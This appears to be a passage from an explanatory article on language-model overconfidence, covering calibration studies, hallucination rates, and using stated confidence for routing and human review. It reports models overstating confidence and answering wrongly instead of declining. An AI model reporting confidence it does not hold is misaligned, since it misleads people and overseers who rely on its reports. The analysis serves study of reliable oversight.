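*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on five tasks. Participants predicted the results of American football games and the winners of nine Academy Awards, named objects in quick sketches, and answered two sets of two-option questions, one about popular culture and one, based on non-public data, about an unnamed university. After each task, they estimated their total score. The table gives their average estimate minus their actual score, in percentage points. These estimates can differ from confidence in single answers.

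| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football results | −2 | +1 | +9 | – | – |
| Academy Awards | +7 | +7 | 0 | – | – |
| Sketches | +2 | +18 | +67 | – | – |
| Popular culture | −8 | +15 | +30 | −5 | +2 |
| University facts | +4 | +22 | +12 | +3 | +11 |

The football task is close to a representative set because it covered every game over ten weeks (nine for ChatGPT), not just difficult ones. ChatGPT's estimates were almost exactly right on average, but it predicted only 134 games, so chance could have moved its accuracy by about 8 percentage points either way.

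ChatGPT and Google's models switched order in overconfidence three times across the five tasks. The researchers used newer versions of the models as they came out, which weakens this evidence against a stable trait. Only GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 were tested on both question sets without a version change. On both sets, GPT-4o overestimated its total by more than Claude Haiku 3.5 did, even though it was more accurate and higher accuracy normally reduces overestimation. This is consistent with a stable trait, but the comparison covers only two models and two question sets.

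On the popular-culture set, five of the six pairs of models tended to be overconfident on the same questions, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.83. The models' overconfidence on each question was almost unrelated to people's. A set of questions can therefore make many models look overconfident without having the same effect on people.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best candidate for a model with a stable level of overconfidence. It overestimated its total score by only 3 points on the university questions, and its confidence was within 2 points of its accuracy on the age-at-death test. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found it the best calibrated of four reasoning models on five benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a counterexample, because it was overconfident by 14 points on yes-or-no questions from Google searches but had an overconfidence score of zero on the age-at-death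 test.

Mei and colleagues also correlated calibration error with accuracy across the five benchmarks. The correlation was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to −1 for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They take a strong correlation as a sign that a model's confidence stays high when its accuracy is low. But the correlation doesn't show how much confidence changes. If confidence falls by half as much as accuracy, the gap still grows linearly as accuracy drops, and the correlation is still −1. Each correlation is also based on only five points.

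Researchers could test directly for a stable trait by giving dozens of models several unrelated question sets and checking whether, among models with similar accuracy, overconfidence on one set predicts overconfidence on another. No published study appears to have done this for stated confidence.

### How often models guess when they don't know

Some of the largest differences between current models are in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It includes a "hallucination rate":

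hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

In its reports from October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time. The rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tested at maximum reasoning effort, and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

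All the models get the same questions, but the rate covers only the ones a model fails to answer correctly, and these differ between models. Suppose a model misses 60 questions out of 100. It declines 30 that look obscure and gives wrong answers to 30 that look familiar, so its rate is 50%. A newer version learns the answers to 25 of the obscure questions and otherwise behaves the same. It now misses 35 questions, and its 30 wrong answers give a rate of 86%. If it had learned the answers to 25 of the familiar-looking questions instead, its rate would be 5 out of 35, or 14%.

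A model can also have a high rate while giving few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the benchmark's highest net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At maximum effort, it got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. A model that never declines or gives a partial answer would also have a rate of 100%, whether it got 30% or 95% of the questions right. The rate therefore measures a tendency to answer, not the gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

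One advantage of the hallucination rate over the overconfidence score is that it doesn't change when a benchmark drops questions the model answers correctly, because it never included them. Dropping those questions can raise the overconfidence score. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from version 1.1, which lowered most models' net scores.

The tendency to guess can change greatly from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Unless the two models missed very different questions, the difference in those questions can't explain a 41-point fall. If guessing reflects a trait, it belongs to a particular version, not to language models in general or to one company's models.

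### Asking before, after and without the answers

In the last three of Cash and colleagues' tasks, participants first answered a few practice questions and learned the correct answers. They then predicted how many questions they would get right in the main round, completed it without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right.

People lowered their estimates after each of the three tasks, while the models raised theirs in eight of ten cases. On the sketches, ChatGPT predicted that it would get 13.2 out of 20 right, got 12.5 right, and afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini predicted 10.0 and got 0.9 right, but afterwards estimated 14.4. If Gemini did as badly in practice, feedback on five sketches should have been enough for it to predict a low score.

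Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use their experience of answering, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models may have no equivalent. Claude Haiku 3.5 did lower its estimates after both question sets and became better calibrated, so a university news article, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, goes too far in saying that only the humans appeared able to adjust.

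Xu and colleagues' method, in which the model estimates its total score without answering the questions, had a much larger effect. On the SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o went from 56 points of overconfidence to 11 points of underconfidence.

This method makes two changes, because the model judges a batch of questions and doesn't answer them. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer ten questions and then estimate how many it had got right, which helps separate the effects of the two changes. It estimated 78% and got 36% right, so it was overconfident by 42 points. Judging a batch therefore reduced overconfidence by 14 points, and leaving out the answers reduced it by another 53. On the easier Google questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was between 75% and 78% with all three methods, so the method mattered much more on hard questions.

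As with Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving out the answers made Llama 3 70B's calibration worse on the easy college biology questions, raising its error from 1.4 points to 17.1. Llama got 90% right, which limits its overconfidence to 10 points, so most of the new error must be underconfidence.

Telling a model to play a role also changes its confidence. In Xu and colleagues' tests, models estimated their scores to be higher when playing an expert and lower when playing a layman, although their accuracy was similar. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were underconfident in every role that specified a race, gender or age, and more so when playing women than men.

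Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a new session and asked it to find flaws. In one example, the model had said with 75% confidence that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra in 1961, when the right answer was 1969. After the review, confidence in the 1961 answer fell to 20%. Across three difficult benchmarks, this kind of review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. How researchers ask for confidence can therefore affect how models compare with each other, as well as their average confidence.

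These results are the strongest evidence against overconfidence being a stable trait. A stable trait should persist when the prompt changes, but GPT-4o went from extreme overconfidence to underconfidence on the same questions.

### Training and longer reasoning

Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, cite earlier studies that found this further training pushes stated confidence towards certainty. Their own data fit this finding. The base models' average stated confidence was 60% to 67% for Qwen2.5 7B and 45% to 52% for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the benchmark. For the versions with further training, it was about 88%.

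The size of this increase is uncertain because the Llama base model's average confidence on the MMLU benchmark was 48.5% in one of Miao and Ungar's experiments and 18.7% in another. Both are far below 88%. The comparison also can't separate the effect of human preferences from that of learning to follow instructions.

Such an effect is plausible because people who rate replies may prefer those that sound sure. Mei and colleagues also point out that the objectives of this kind of training aren't proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities, as the Brier score does. Benchmarks may add to the problem. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that grading with no penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question.

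Some small models report almost the same confidence whatever the question. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57% right but gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. Larger models can do much the same. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that typical stated confidence on 2,487 US medical exam questions was 90% for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for GPT-3.5.

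Cacioli then tried to train Gemma to be less overconfident. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set its target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. In the first attempt, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to report high confidence every time. The choice of training questions had produced overconfidence, as the choice of test questions can.

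A second attempt, which Cacioli hadn't planned in advance, used all 2,000 questions. On new trivia questions, the model then gave a confidence of 5% for about half of its answers and 95% for the other half. Its average confidence was about 50%, which matched its accuracy, and its AUROC rose to 0.77. It was still poorly calibrated, since it was right on 77% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence and 22% of those it gave with 5% confidence. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. Still, the overconfidence was in the model and wasn't hard to change, since a short round of training removed a score of more than 30 points.

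Longer reasoning can reduce or increase overconfidence. Mei and colleagues varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini could reason and averaged the results. On GPQA, a set of expert science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, while calibration error rose much more.

Confidence probably rose on both GPQA and SimpleQA. If the GPQA figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, confidence must have risen by about 5 points, because otherwise the calibration error would have fallen by as much as accuracy rose, 10.8 points. More reasoning improved calibration on GPQA because accuracy rose more than confidence. On SimpleQA, where reasoning does little to help a model that doesn't know a name or date, it mainly made the models more confident in wrong answers.

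### An internal signal of accuracy

Miao and Ungar found that the calculations inside small models indicate when the models are likely to be wrong, so a lack of this information doesn't explain the high confidence they report. Each layer of a language model turns text into a list of thousands of numbers. Miao and Ungar had models answer each question 50 times, then looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that tracked how often the answers were right. In Qwen2.5 7B, the resulting estimate had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

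They also found a direction that tracked the model's stated confidence, and measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. When the researchers pushed the model's internal numbers along a direction for stated confidence, the percentages the model reported rose or fell accordingly.

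A cosine near zero is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The result also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar compared the average internal numbers for high and low values of each quantity, the cosine was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. That difference fits the finding that GPT-4o was far less overconfident when it didn't have to answer, though GPT-4o is a much larger model.

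Cacioli's results make the separation more convincing. On the trivia questions where Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, an estimate from its internal numbers reached 0.81. The model therefore contained information about which answers were right that its stated confidence didn't reflect. The result doesn't show that the model normally uses this information, because the researchers had to train the estimate on answers they had already marked right or wrong.

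This matters for the artifact hypothesis, which assumes that a judge's confidence comes from learned success rates. In Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory, a person who relies on a cue that is right 91% of the time reports about 91%, so her report needs no separate explanation. For a model, there is an extra step between the internal estimate and the reported number:

overconfidence score = (stated confidence − internal estimate) + (internal estimate − success rate in the reference class) + (success rate in the reference class − success rate on the test),

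where every term is an average over the questions. As with people, accurate learning and random sampling remove the last two differences, apart from chance. Neither affects the gap between the internal estimate and the stated confidence.

Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions in a domain right and its internal estimates average 70%, but it always reports 95% confidence. On a random sample, its overconfidence score is +25. If a tester picks questions that lower its accuracy to 50%, the score rises to +45. Random sampling removes the 20 points caused by the tester's choice of questions, but not the 25 caused by how the model reports its confidence.

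A model may also have had little chance to learn what its confidence percentages should mean. The text it learns from contains other people's statements of confidence but no record of how often the model's own answers were right. Randomly sampling questions could still produce an overconfidence score near zero, but only if the confidence the model tends to report happens to be close to its accuracy in that domain.

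### Habits of reporting

If a model's stated confidence is largely separate from its internal signal, "95%" may be more a figure of speech than a belief about the answer. The model could have learned from human writing that answers come with high percentages, and from human ratings that people like such answers. Cash and colleagues raise the possibility that models merely repeat the kinds of confidence judgments found in their training text. On this view, researchers who call a model overconfident are describing how it talks rather than how it judges its own knowledge. The effects of role-playing support this view, since a model's accuracy hardly changes when it plays a layman.

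But habit doesn't fully explain the models' confidence reports. When GPT-4o estimated its confidence without answering the questions, its estimates were much lower for SimpleQA than for the Google questions, so they depended on the questions' content. Cash and colleagues also found that confidence in individual answers somewhat distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the popular-culture questions. Oppenheimer, a co-author of the study, told Bittel that "we still don't know exactly how AI estimates its confidence".

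The problem also affects which questions models answer, not just the confidence they report. A model that only exaggerated its percentages could still decline questions it was likely to miss. When GPT-5.6 Sol didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 92% of the time instead of declining, so either it couldn't tell that it was likely to miss those questions or it answered anyway. Answering anyway could be another trained habit, and the much lower rate of OpenAI's next model suggests that developers can change it.

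## Relying on stated confidence in oversight and routing

People who build systems around a language model need to know which of its answers they can accept without checking. A router keeps a cheap model's answer when that model's confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise calls a stronger model. An overseer sends low-confidence cases to a person. Either method can work even when the model is badly overconfident, and calibration on average doesn't guarantee success.

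### What a threshold needs from confidence

Suppose a model reports 99%, 95% and 90% confidence on equal shares of its cases and is right on 90%, 70% and 50% of them, respectively, so it is overconfident at every level. A hospital whose doctors have time to check a third of the cases can still use these reports, because this requires only discrimination, and the cases marked 90% contain the most errors. If the hospital instead checks every answer with less than 90% confidence, it will check nothing, and 30% of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Using a threshold this way requires calibration, because the hospital treats the reported confidence as the actual chance that the answer is right.

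Whether an operator needs calibrated confidence therefore depends on how they set the threshold for seeking a second opinion, not on whether that opinion comes from a model or a person. Overseers with a fixed number of reviewers usually need only discrimination, meaning that stated confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Routers with an accuracy target also need either calibration or a threshold based on checked answers.

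DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the face-value threshold from costs. Acting on an answer that has probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error. A review costs the same either way, so the system should act when

p > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold for acting on an answer without review is 90% confidence. If the model's stated confidence is 15 points too high, answers with a 75% chance of being right will meet that threshold, and acting on one of them will cost as much as 2.5 reviews on average.

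An operator can correct that bias by rescaling the confidence values, but rescaling doesn't help a hospital that can check only a third of its cases. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that rescaling doesn't change which third ranks last if it preserves the order of the answers. They compare real systems with a perfect ranking, which would put every right answer above every wrong one. If a model is 80% accurate, a perfect ranking would let an operator accept 80% of the answers without an error, or 90% of them with 89% accuracy.

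For routing to help, the large model must also correct the small model's answer. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that this happens mostly on questions of medium difficulty, because the small model already gets the easy ones right and both models miss the hardest ones. A router can therefore send the wrong questions to the large model even when confidence in the small model's answer is perfectly calibrated.

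### Stated confidence and the alternatives

In small models, stated confidence is a poor basis for routing even after recalibration. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. On 842 questions, they compared recalibrated stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Agreement had twice the resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, although stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070).

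Stated confidence had low error because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never exceeded 50% after recalibration, so a router with a 90% threshold would have accepted no answers there. Stated confidence also depended heavily on the wording of the request. Confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with confidence on a five-label scale from "certain" to "no idea".

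Stronger models can do much better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had language models decide which of two responses was better and state a probability for each verdict. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench, which consists mostly of ordinary preferences, and 0.91 on JudgeBench, which covers difficult questions with objectively correct answers. When the models judged free-standing prose without a reference text, none of their verdicts were much better than chance, but the three models' average confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.96.

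Sampling several answers often gives a better signal than asking for a number, but it is expensive. In Pishehvar and colleagues' test on school maths problems, disagreement among a small model's answers detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.871. Using it to choose which questions to escalate gave up to nine points more accuracy than choosing at random. However, the router has to draw those answers for every question, including the ones it keeps. If it draws k answers and escalates a share r of the questions, routing is cheaper than always calling the large model only when

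cost of a large-model answer / cost of a small-model answer > k / (1 − r).

If the small model answers each question ten times and 30% of questions are escalated, routing saves money only when the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer as the small one. The large model in this test was about twelve times the size of the small one, so if cost is proportional to size, always using the large model would be cheaper. Stated confidence requires only one answer from the small model, which lowers the required ratio to about 1.4.

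Pishehvar and colleagues also found that a promising signal may only detect how hard a question looks. On artificial arithmetic problems, disagreement seemed to work well, but a rule based only on the number of digits and operations did equally well without calling a model. Operators should therefore compare any confidence signal with a simple estimate of difficulty, because a signal that beats the estimate contains information about the particular answer as well as the kind of question.

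Other studies differ on how much is lost by using stated confidence. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) found stated confidence unusable for deciding which answers people should review. Routing by agreement among five answers got 55.2% of 500 questions right, compared with 52.4% for escalating about as many questions at random. Output probabilities aren't always a good substitute. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49 for the answer probabilities of three Qwen3.5 models used as judges, so these judges tended to be more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their correct ones. A score based on the steps of their written reasoning reached 0.56 to 0.70.

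Training can narrow the gap between stated confidence and the alternatives. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3-8B model that had been rewarded for accurate confidence. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematical benchmarks. Using the probabilities of the digits in its confidence report gave 0.84, and averaging its reports over repeated answers gave 0.85. All three are versions of the same report, so the small differences between them don't show how stated confidence compares with an independent signal.

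### How the mix of cases changes accuracy

Suppose answers with at least 90% stated confidence are right 94% of the time on a system's ordinary traffic and 70% of the time on a hard benchmark. The operator wants accepted answers to be right at least 90% of the time. If a fifth of the accepted answers come from cases like those in the benchmark, their accuracy is

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 70% = 89.2%,

which is just below the target.

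| Share of accepted answers from hard cases | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 60 |
| 10% | 91.6% | 84 |
| 20% | 89.2% | 108 |
| 50% | 82.0% | 180 |
| 100% | 70.0% | 300 |

The system meets its target as long as hard cases make up no more than a sixth of the accepted answers. How many hard cases it can receive depends on whether the model is less confident on them. If the model reports at least 90% confidence on 80% of ordinary cases and 50% of hard ones, hard cases reach a fifth of the accepted answers when they are 29% of the traffic. If it is equally confident on both kinds, hard cases reach a fifth when they are 20% of the traffic. A threshold is therefore more vulnerable to a change in the mix of cases when the model's confidence doesn't vary with difficulty.

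An operator who looks only at the benchmark may conclude that the model's confidence is uninformative and have reviewers check every answer. On ordinary traffic, those reviewers would check 1,000 confident answers to find 60 errors, although the system already met its target. This mistake is especially likely with benchmarks that kept only questions models got wrong.

In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested routing based on output probabilities, using a small and a larger model from each of three families in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They measured the small model's confidence as the gap between the probabilities of its two highest-ranked options. Escalating the half of the questions with the lowest confidence to the larger model gave accuracy 1.4 to 4.7 points higher than random escalation on reading comprehension, and 2.5 to 5.6 points higher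 on topic classification.

On a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, confidence was almost useless for finding the questions that the larger model would correct, with an average AUROC of 0.51. Routing by confidence did significantly better than random escalation in only one of the three families, by 1.1 points. A developer who had used only this test would have rejected a signal that helped on the other two tests. Still, the result was correct for the difficult test, where routing by confidence reached 20% to 25% accuracy and a perfect choice of questions would have reached 33% to 36%.

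The opposite mistake is to set a threshold on easy cases and trust it on harder ones. Li and colleagues chose thresholds for several cheap judges on 96 pairs of responses, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from the harder JudgeBench. When a judge's confidence fell below its threshold, the pair went to GPT-6 Astra. The rule allowed a loss of up to two points compared with using GPT-6 Astra for everything.

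| Cheap judge | Threshold | Change on RewardBench | Change on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.70 | +1.2 points | −7.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | +0.5 points | −4.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | −0.1 points | −0.7 points |

These judges stated their probabilities in words, so the results apply directly to stated confidence. The first two lost far more than two points on the difficult pairs. But 83% of the test pairs came from RewardBench, so their overall losses were only about 0.3 and 0.4 points, and an operator who looked only at the total would have missed the problem. GPT-4.1 mini stayed close to GPT-6 Astra on both benchmarks, but at that threshold the system accepted only 8% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on JudgeBench and so saved almost nothing there.

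### Checking a random sample of the system's own cases

An operator can avoid both mistakes by measuring accuracy on the cases the system really handles. The operator has someone check a random sample of accepted answers, then uses the measured accuracy in place of the stated confidence. If answers marked 90% are right 94% of the time, the operator should treat them as 94% reliable, whatever the model scored on a benchmark.

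The number of answers to check depends on the precision needed. For a 95% confidence interval that extends d on either side of an accuracy p, the sample size is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d².

With p = 0.94 and d = 0.02, this gives about 540 answers, all of which must be above the threshold. If the system accepts only 60% of its cases, a random sample from all traffic would need about 900 cases.

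A sample of 540 answers is enough to show that a system with 94% accuracy meets a 90% target, since the interval runs from about 92% to 96%. Showing that a system with 89.2% accuracy misses the target would take about 5,800 checked answers. A cautious operator can instead require the whole interval to be above the target and accept that some adequate systems will fail.

Some published routers rely on far fewer cases. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) sets each threshold with 15 examples per dataset. If a source is 94% accurate, a sample of 15 answers has about a 40% chance of containing no errors.

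Choosing the threshold on the same sample adds another problem, because a threshold can look best by chance. Li and colleagues simulated this choice 2,000 times for each sample size. When they chose the cheapest threshold whose measured loss was within two points, its true loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of the simulations, whatever the sample size. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to be within two points, the true loss exceeded that limit about 5% of the time with 96 labelled pairs. Choosing separate thresholds for the easy and difficult benchmarks reduced this rate to 0.6%.

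They then tested the cautious rule on two new sets of difficult questions, with 100 labelled pairs for each. The cheap judge was JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each verdict but no text. The rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and the system sent 74% of the 570 remaining pairs to GPT-6 Astra. The system matched GPT-6 Astra's 90.2% accuracy and saved about a quarter of the fee. On an easier test, a threshold of 0.9 had been enough, and the system had escalated only a quarter of the pairs.

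Recalibrating on one kind of case can make confidence worse on another. Li and colleagues fitted a standard correction that adjusts all of a judge's probabilities by the same rule. The best correction made JEV more confident on ordinary preferences and less confident on the other two tasks. On new cases, it improved the probabilities on one of the three tasks and worsened them on the other two.

Overall accuracy can also hide differences between groups of users. When Hossen and colleagues used one threshold for all four languages, the share of questions escalated to the larger model differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Escalating the same share in each language removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy.

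The sample must include answers the system would normally accept. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting where an expert checks only the cases the model defers, so mistakes in the answers it keeps go undetected. The paper's algorithm starts without information about how accurate answers are at each confidence level. It decides whether to defer using a cautiously low estimate of that accuracy, which it updates as the expert's answers arrive. The algorithm therefore doesn't require calibrated confidence, as long as the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

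*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a method that uses a model's stated confidence to decide which of its labels people should check. An operator who checks one in five low-confidence answers and one in fifty high-confidence ones can count each checked answer as five or fifty, respectively, when making an estimate. Poor confidence makes this estimate less precise, but even badly miscalibrated confidence leaves it right on average, because the operator knows each answer's chance of being checked.

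### Guarantees and changing cases

A checked sample can also provide a formal guarantee. Conformal prediction, which *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reviews, scores each checked case by how badly the model's output fits the right answer. With 99 checked cases, a new case is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking of scores, so its score has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest checked score. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is miscalibrated.

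The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning the new case is as likely as any checked case to take any given place in the ranking. If hard cases become more common after the operator draws the sample, new cases will have bad scores more often, and the 90% figure will no longer apply.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to a different problem, proves that the guaranteed probability falls by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new cases. This distance is the largest change in the probability of any group of cases. If a fifth of the new cases are of a kind missing from the sample, the distance is at most 0.2, so a 94% guarantee falls to 74%. In the traffic example, accuracy fell only to 89.2%. The 74% guarantee would still be true, but it would be of little use to an operator with a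 90% target.

Guarantees can also fail when the cases stay the same but the model changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. It varied their temperature, which controls how random their output is, and their quantization, which stores their internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Tests that kept the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable the guarantees would be under other settings. An operator should repeat the check after changing the model's settings, and certainly after replacing the model.

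Operators also need to know what a guarantee covers. Some methods limit the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. If that limit is 5% and the system accepts half of its cases, up to 10% of the accepted answers can be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* aims instead to control the error rate among accepted answers, which is the rate that matters to people who rely on them.

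A guarantee on a system's error rate can be valid but useless if the confidence signal is so weak that the system answers few or no questions. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics with five methods that reward accurate confidence, then tested them on other kinds of reasoning. They looked for confidence thresholds that would certify an error rate of at most 20% among accepted answers. They used a random half of the new questions to set the thresholds, so the calibration and test questions were of the same kind. Even so, no threshold qualified for any of the five methods, and the system had to decline every question. Further training designed to make the models use more of the confidence scale let the system answer 17% to 23% of the questions, compared with the 54.5% that a perfect ranking would have allowed.

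The extra training also helped with routing. The researchers paired their Qwen3-8B models with the stronger Qwen3.7-Flash on mathematical questions and allowed a certified loss of two percentage points. With one training method, the share of questions sent to the stronger model fell from 83% to 33%, while accuracy stayed at about 83%. Before the extra training, this model had given most of its answers one of a few confidence values, and a threshold can't separate answers with the same confidence.

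Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests such methods on streams of 30,000 questions that switch between Google searches and trivia. These methods can adjust only after feedback reveals some of the system's mistakes, so they don't protect the first users affected by a change.

### When a person gives the second opinion

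Calculations about deferral often assume that people judge the deferred cases as well as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician chose treatments for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur alone or together.

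The researchers focused on diagnoses the AI had got wrong, along with a few it had got right. Without AI, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. When they saw the AI's predictions, this fell to 50%. For another group, the system hid its predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians failed to treat conditions more often than without AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, though the instructions told them not to.

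These results came from an almost ideal deferral system, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. A system that relies on stated confidence would miss some. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicted a dangerous complication of brain haemorrhage. Its average confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

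Two other medical studies found similar problems. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a model recommended which drugs patients could stop taking. Its confidence was never below 54%, even when it was wrong, and deferring uncertain cases to reviewers improved accuracy only marginally. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of 2,298 images of children's wrists. Each study covers one medical task, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, so newer models may still give useful confidence scores.

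Some systems let the model decide when to consult a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They gave the models a hint with a known accuracy and recorded how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They then removed the hint and used the escalation rate to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons, or 66%.

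GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because its errors on different kinds of cases cancelled out. Its average inferred belief was 80% and its accuracy was 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points of underconfidence on loans to 27 points of overconfidence in judging whether online comments were toxic.

The models also differed in how accurate they had to be before they acted instead of escalating. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when its accuracy was about 53%. Llama 3.3 70B would have escalated more than half even if it were certain to be right. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model raised its share to 100% when the prompt included a hint about accuracy, but the share fell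 to about 84% without the hint. The model had learned to combine a given accuracy with the penalties, which is easier than estimating its own accuracy.

Studies of how people rely on AI can have the same selection problem as studies of models. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) deliberately used challenging puzzles and law-school questions, and in two of its three studies the researchers chose them so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. This gives participants a reason to think about the AI's advice. But someone who accepts every answer would be right 60% of the time in such a study and 94% of the time on the ordinary traffic described earlier, so a finding that people trust the AI too much in the study doesn't show that they would do so on ordinary traffic.

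### Selection that arises in use

Users select questions, as testers do, and they may bring harder problems as a system improves. If hard cases rise from 10% to 30% of accepted answers in the traffic example, accuracy falls from 91.6% to 86.8% even though the model hasn't changed. An operator can detect this by repeating the random sample regularly.

Routing also selects difficult cases for the stronger model. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra was right on 90% of all 4,850 judgments, but on only 75% of the 1,106 where JEV's confidence was below 0.9. An operator who calibrated GPT-6 Astra on all traffic would overestimate its accuracy on the cases a router sends it. The random sample for a second-stage model should therefore come from the cases that reach that stage.

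A system may also generate several answers and keep the most confident one. This favours answers whose confidence is too high, a problem known as the winner's curse or optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses it for systems that repeatedly choose the best-scoring change to themselves, but the same formula applies to confidence. If the scores are right on average, then

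expected overestimate = (1 − h²) × σ × κ,

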